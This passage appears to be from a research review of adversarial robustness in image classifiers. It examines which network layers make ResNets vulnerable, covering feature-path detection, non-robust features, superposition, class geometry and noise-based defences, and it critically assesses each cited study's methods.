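Their first version contained an error, discovered by Fort, that allowed perturbations ten times too large. The figures above are from the corrected version. The defence still keeps more accuracy than an ordinary network, which has none at this budget. But most of the images it classified correctly under AutoAttack were misclassified under their attack, so layers that disagree under an attack on the output can still fail together when the attacker targets their combined prediction.

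### Following an image's path through the layers

A defender can also use hidden layers to detect an attack. Sun and colleagues did this in 2025 with a ResNet-18 that had only standard training. For each class, they averaged the training images' features after every residual block. These averages form a path through the network, and a clean image should stay close to the path of its class. An attacked image should start near the correct class's path and end near another's, so it fits neither path well.

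At every block, the method computes the cosine of the angle between an image's features and each class average. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way. The method combines these values into one score per class and flags the image if the highest score is below 0.6855. If the image is flagged, three of the earlier blocks vote, each for the class with the closest average. Otherwise, the network's ordinary prediction stands.

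For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the method detected attacked images with 82.8% accuracy. The vote raised accuracy under attack from 4.9% to 46.1% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 92.24% to 80.01%. Unflagged images keep their ordinary prediction, so the detector must have wrongly flagged at least 12% of the clean images.

Sun and colleagues used 20 steps of AutoPGD at 8/255, which maximised only the loss at the network's output and did not take the detector into account. An attacker who knew of the detector could also try to keep the features close to the path of a wrong class, using the gradient of the cosine. This would be much like the activation attack applied at several layers. Sun and colleagues did not try it, so the 46.1% is not comparable with the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks.

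Sun and colleagues chose the threshold to separate clean from attacked images as well as possible, and chose the voting blocks by their accuracy on attacked images, although they describe the method as needing no prior information about attacks. Another attack could require a different threshold or different blocks. The result does show that the earlier blocks of a standard ResNet-18 often preserve evidence of the correct class when the attacker has no reason to remove it.

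### The best target and the weakest layer

In Huang's experiments, the best layer to target depended on the network under attack. Targeting stage 3 of ResNet-18 fooled other networks most often, but left ResNet-18 itself with 7.6% accuracy, compared with 3.3% after ordinary I-FGSM. Targeting stage 4 worked best against ResNet-18, lowering its accuracy to 1.8%. ResNet-18's weights were the same in both cases, so the best layer to target is not necessarily the weakest layer.

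The best layer to target also changed with the guide. When Huang used a single FGSM step as the guide, the best layer was the final linear layer for fooling SENet-18, stage 4 for DenseNet-121 and stage 3 for GoogLeNet.

The layer that CLAT identifies as most critical in ResNet-18 is also in stage 3, but this is weak evidence that stage 3 is fragile. CLAT measures how much a perturbation grows in one adversarially trained network, whereas an attack transfers only if other networks respond to the same change. An attack on a weakness peculiar to one ResNet-18 would transfer poorly, even if the weakness were severe.

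For whole networks, too, vulnerability to attack and usefulness as a source of attacks on other networks seem to be different properties. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, picked one from each tenth of the ranking, and used each of the ten as a source for nine attacks on the other defended networks. The correlation between a source's robustness and the success of its perturbations ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack. With ten sources, correlations of this size can easily arise by chance, so the test found no clear link but could have missed a moderate one.

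## Why some layers would be weaker than others

Experiments have produced conflicting results about which layers make a network vulnerable, partly because they measure different things. A theory of why adversarial examples exist could help settle the matter if experiments confirmed its predictions about which layers are weak. Proposed causes include patterns in the training images, the way a layer stores information, the way it arranges the classes, and changes during training. Most of these theories were not designed to explain differences between layers, so predictions about layers have to be derived from them and have had little direct testing.

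### Useful patterns that people can't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks learn non-robust features, which are patterns that help to classify images but that a small perturbation can reverse. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry something looks, whether or not a single layer computes it.

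With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average. It is also robust if the average stays positive after an attacker has chosen the worst perturbation for every image:

E[ min_δ y · f(x + δ) ] > 0.

Suppose one feature is 1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, and an attacker can shift it by 2.5. If cats are labelled 1 and dogs −1, the average of the feature times the label falls from 1 on clean images to −1.5 under attack. A second feature, also 1 or −1, has the right sign for only 90% of the images, but the attacker can shift it by just 0.05, so its average falls from 0.8 to 0.75. Standard training favours the first feature because it is more accurate on clean images.

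To test whether networks can learn from non-robust features alone, Ilyas and colleagues did the following:

1. Train a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 in the standard way.
2. Choose a wrong class for each training image, and use PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 to make the network predict it.
3. Label the altered image with that wrong class. A person now sees, for example, a frog labelled "horse".
4. Train a new network on these images only, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

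The new network classified 63.3% of the test images correctly when the wrong labels were random. When every class had a fixed wrong label, so that all frogs were labelled "horse", it still scored 43.7%. The second result is more striking, because a network that learned only what people can see would call every frog in the test set a horse. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated both tests in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

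The experiment does not identify a particular layer as responsible. The attack used the whole network, and the new network could have used any combination of its layers to detect the resulting patterns. Other architectures could also learn from the same images, and the better an architecture learned from them, the more often adversarial examples made for the original ResNet-50 fooled a standard network with that architecture. This suggests that different networks learn similar patterns from the data, but not that they compute them at the same depth.

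Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove non-robust features from the training images. They altered each image until it gave the final linear layer of an adversarially trained network nearly the same inputs as a second image, then labeled it with the second image's label. Standard training on the altered images gave 85.40% clean accuracy and 21.85% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Robust accuracy was 0% after standard training on the original images and 70.90% after adversarial training. They matched the final layer's inputs because these contain everything that layer uses, so the result isn't evidence that the weakness arises in that layer.

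In Crawford and colleagues' version of this test, the network given standard training on the new images had 2.0% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. Most of the successful attacks on the new network again relied on non-robust features. Crawford and colleagues concluded that a feature's robustness depends on how a network processes an image as well as on the image itself. Their conclusion allows for differences between layers, but they did not look for any.

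### Errors peculiar to one network

Some adversarial examples, which Crawford and colleagues call adversarial bugs, exploit accidents of a single network's weights instead of patterns in the data. To identify them, they trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and measured how much a perturbation changed the copies' average prediction. A score of 1 means the average prediction changed as much as it differs between clean images of the two classes involved. A score near 0 means the perturbation hardly affected the copies.

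The table gives the share of successful adversarial examples that scored below 0.1. All the networks are ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-10. "Sharpness-aware training" refers to sharpness-aware minimisation, which SAFER also uses.

| Budget | Standard training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
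| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

When Crawford and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment with perturbations designed not to affect the copies, the new networks scored 11.3% and 7.8%, about as well as guessing. Small random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes returned about 86% of the images with these perturbations to their original class, whereas 95% of ordinary PGD images kept the wrong class.

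At the usual budget, nearly all attacks on a standard network exploit patterns that other copies also use. For an adversarially trained network, more than a third of successful attacks may depend on its particular weights. Layer rankings such as CLAT's come from adversarially trained networks, so they could partly reflect those particular weights and differ between training runs. A standard network may still have many bugs despite the low share at 8/255, because a larger budget lets PGD keep altering the image after the label has changed, which may itself make the perturbation transfer.

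### Fine detail and texture

The idea that networks rely too much on fine detail leads to a clearer prediction about layers. Spatial frequency is low where brightness changes slowly across an image and high where it alternates from pixel to pixel. Adversarial perturbations often look like high-frequency noise, and the stem is the first layer that can block or pass it.

For example, a 3 by 3 filter whose weights are all 1/9 averages the pixels beneath it. If an attacker raises all nine pixels by 8 brightness levels, the output rises by 8. If the attacker raises five and lowers four by that amount in a checkerboard pattern, the output rises by only 0.9. A filter whose weights alternate between 1/9 and −1/9 does the opposite and passes the checkerboard at full strength. If the stem has many filters of this second kind, later layers receive most of the perturbation.

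Bakiskan and colleagues found that retraining the stem did the most damage, which fits this prediction. But they did not check whether the retrained filters passed more high-frequency detail. Their other experiments also suggest that later layers can learn to ignore much of what standard early filters let through.

Texture is harder to tie to particular layers than high frequency is. Fur or bark is a pattern that repeats over an area, and detecting it may take several layers. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) hypothesizes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of meaningful objects, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. In the small-image version of ResNet-18, such features could form in the middle layers.

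One way to test the role of the first layers is to replace them with hand-designed filters. *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* compares two such designs on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur and other natural corruptions. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 39.2% of them correctly. A front end modelled on the brain's primary visual cortex raised this to 40.3%, but fixed striped filters called Gabor filters lowered it to 37.5%. These effects are small and conflicting, so they are weak evidence that the early filters are responsible, and the comparison involved no adversarial attack.

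### More concepts than dimensions

A layer can represent more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each one a direction that overlaps slightly with others. This is called superposition. If aᵢ is the strength of concept i and vᵢ is its direction, with length 1, the layer's output is the sum of all aᵢvᵢ. Reading concept j from this output gives

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all i other than j.

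The sum is interference from the other concepts. Suppose that "whiskers" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 20 other concepts. If two of these have a strength of 1 in an ordinary image, they add only 0.2 to the "whiskers" reading. An attacker who raises all 20 by 0.5 adds 1.0, as much as real whiskers would. As in the earlier pixel example, many small changes all move a sum the same way, but here they occur inside a layer.

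Superposition therefore predicts weakness in layers that represent many overlapping concepts. The final linear layer of ResNet-18 has 512 inputs, so some of the directions for ImageNet's 1,000 classes have to overlap, but the directions for CIFAR-10's ten classes don't have to. The prediction for the hidden layers is unclear because nobody knows how many concepts each one represents. Stage 1 has only 64 channels at each position, but it may also represent fewer concepts than stage 4.

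In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) first tested the idea on toy networks that compress 100 numbers into 20 and then reconstruct them. When fewer of the 100 numbers were active at once, the networks used more superposition and were generally easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced superposition. However, networks that stored concepts in opposite pairs were less vulnerable than their amount of superposition suggested.

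Gorton and Lewis then used sparse autoencoders to examine ImageNet networks. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's output as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, where each entry is meant to represent one concept. The more robust a network was, the more accurately the autoencoders reconstructed its features. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other explanation. But adversarial training might also make a network use fewer concepts or make its channels more alike, and either change could make the features easier to reconstruct.

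They also counted the dictionary entries that were active on clean and attacked images:

| Position | Clean images | FGSM | PGD | PGD relative to clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stem | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 | 1.1 times |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 | 1.3 times |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 | 1.2 times |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 | 1.4 times |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 | 2.8 times |

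The jump in stage 4 agrees with *A Few Large Shifts*, in which perturbations to ImageNet images most often grew fastest between stages 3 and 4 of ResNet-18. But it does not show that superposition in stage 4 causes the errors. An autoencoder trained on ordinary images may need many entries to describe any unusual output, whatever the cause. FGSM also hardly changed the count in stage 4, although one-step attacks like it usually fool standard networks on most images. It is also unclear which network the autoencoder study used. The network is described as ResNet-18, but its stages are listed with 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels, the widths of ResNet-50.

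In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores, so that ten class directions had to share as few as two dimensions. If w_s and w_t are the directions of the original and target classes, an attack that moves the features along w_t − w_s should change the score of any other class c, with direction w_c, in proportion to w_c · (w_t − w_s). An attack that changes the prediction from truck to car might also raise the score for "ship" and lower the score for "horse".

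The table compares this prediction with the effects of real perturbations on CIFAR-10, leaving out the original and target classes. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match. The last two columns give the accuracy of the vision transformer (ViT).

| Width of the added layer | Correlation, ViT | Correlation, ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
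| 3 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The match is close when the layer is narrow, but this is partly unavoidable. In a layer with only two dimensions, a perturbation that favours one class over another has little freedom in how it affects the other classes.

The accuracies are stronger evidence against the final layer being the main weakness. In a toy version of the task, Stevinson and colleagues found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts once the layer was as wide as the number of classes. In the ViT, however, widening the layer to a width of ten hardly improved accuracy under attack. The attack made the network misclassify about 80% of the images it had initially classified correctly with the narrowest layer, and 85% with the widest. Interference at the end of the network seems to affect how an attack changes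 the other classes' scores more than whether the attack succeeds.

Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but not necessary. They leave a full analysis of the intermediate layers to future work. Strong weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, produced similar interference without an added layer, so this interference may also occur in ordinary networks.

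### How a layer arranges the classes

*Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (Ren, Du and colleagues, 2026) attributes vulnerability to poor separation between classes inside the network. If a layer places images of cats close to images of dogs, a small change can move an image from one group to the other. The weakest layers should therefore be those where the classes overlap most, usually the early ones.

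Ren and colleagues tested a way to control this arrangement. They trained one layer at a time, froze it and went on to the next, minimising

|d_F / d_B − α| + βL.

Here d_F measures the squared distances between images of different classes, d_B measures those between images of the same class, and L is the usual loss of a temporary linear classifier with random, fixed weights. The numbers α and β set the target ratio and the weight of L. Suppose that a layer gives two cats the values 0 and 1 and two dogs the values 2 and 3. The mean squared distance is 4.5 between the classes and 1 within them, so the ratio is 4.5. Ren and colleagues describe a target only slightly above 1, so the first term would pull these classes closer together rather than maximise their separation.

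In experiments on fully connected networks with three hidden layers, trained on handwritten digits and greyscale CIFAR-10 images, classifiers attached to deeper layers were more accurate and lost accuracy more slowly under FGSM and random noise. A network with ordinary training was less robust.

The order of the layers fits the prediction, but the early layers must still have held the information needed to resist an attack, because later layers can't recover lost information. The early classifiers must have been unable to use it. FGSM is too weak an attack to establish how robust these networks are, and Ren and colleagues did not compare layers under PGD or AutoAttack. Convolutional networks such as ResNet-18 could behave differently.

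### Robustness that fades during training

*Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* describes robustness that appears early in training and then fades. This fading is visible in the features of a ResNet-18. As standard training went on, the features of clean and naturally corrupted images became less similar in the stem and stage 1, but their similarity did not decline steadily in the later stages.

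The study then froze the early layers partway through training and kept training the rest. This raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 42.5%. Resetting the early layers to weights from earlier in training, then training them very slowly, gave 43.1%. Networks with frozen early layers also made fewer errors on images with altered middle and high frequencies. This links the gradual loss of robustness to reliance on fine detail.

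ResNet-18 did slightly worse on damaged images from 100 ImageNet classes the later its early layers were frozen. The tests included freezing from epoch 0, when these layers still have their random initial weights. The benefit of freezing may therefore come from preventing harmful training rather than from preserving something the layers learned early on.

Standard training could also make early layers more sensitive than necessary to adversarial examples. But the study tested natural damage and measured the smoothness of the loss along random directions, which an attacker would not choose. A direct test would freeze the early layers of a ResNet-18 at different epochs and run AutoAttack at 1/255 and 2/255, where a small improvement would still be visible.

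In catastrophic overfitting, a network also gains robustness and then loses it, but this happens during training on one-step attacks. The freezing experiments used no attacks, so they provide no evidence about which layers cause that failure.

### Adding noise to different layers

If some layers are weaker than others, protecting them should help most. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, tried this with random noise in a small network that had three convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. They worked with Fashion MNIST:

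1. Train the network normally, then record how an attack changes the output of one chosen layer.
2. Add random noise to that layer, either equally strong everywhere or shaped to resemble the recorded changes.
3. Freeze this layer and all the layers before it, and retrain the later ones on clean images with the noise switched on.

Noise worked best in the convolutional layers. The table gives accuracy under AutoPGD, a self-adjusting version of PGD, at a budget of 0.10 (25.5/255). "Scaled" noise has a different strength for each output, and "correlated" noise also matches how the outputs vary together.

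| Layer with noise | Equal noise | Scaled noise | Correlated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 50% | 56% | 49% |
| Second convolution | 26% | 37% | 54% |

The advantage of early layers may come partly from the procedure. When Preble and colleagues added noise to the first layer, they retrained the five layers after it, but when they added noise to the fifth, they retrained only one, so the network had more opportunity to adapt to early noise. Retraining the same layers each time would separate the effect of the noise's position from the effect of the number of layers retrained. They also tested a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, but added noise only after its first block, and they did not test a ResNet.

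Noise can also cause gradient masking, because the gradient changes each time the attacker computes it. As a partial check, Preble and colleagues used Square Attack, which doesn't need gradients. At a budget of 0.16, correlated noise in the second layer raised accuracy from 6% to 75% under Square Attack and from 0% to 33% under AutoPGD, which uses gradients. AutoPGD was still the stronger attack, so its gradients were still of some use. But noise also obscures which of Square Attack's changes help.

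An attacker can counter the noise by averaging the gradient over many random draws, as Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues did against the ensemble of hidden layers. Preble and colleagues do not report such a test among their main results, so the true accuracy could be considerably lower. Even without this averaging, correlated noise did worse than adversarial training, with 57% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.10, compared with 74%. Attacking the retrained network with the noise switched off would also help show whether its later layers had become more robust or the noise was mainly disrupting the attack.
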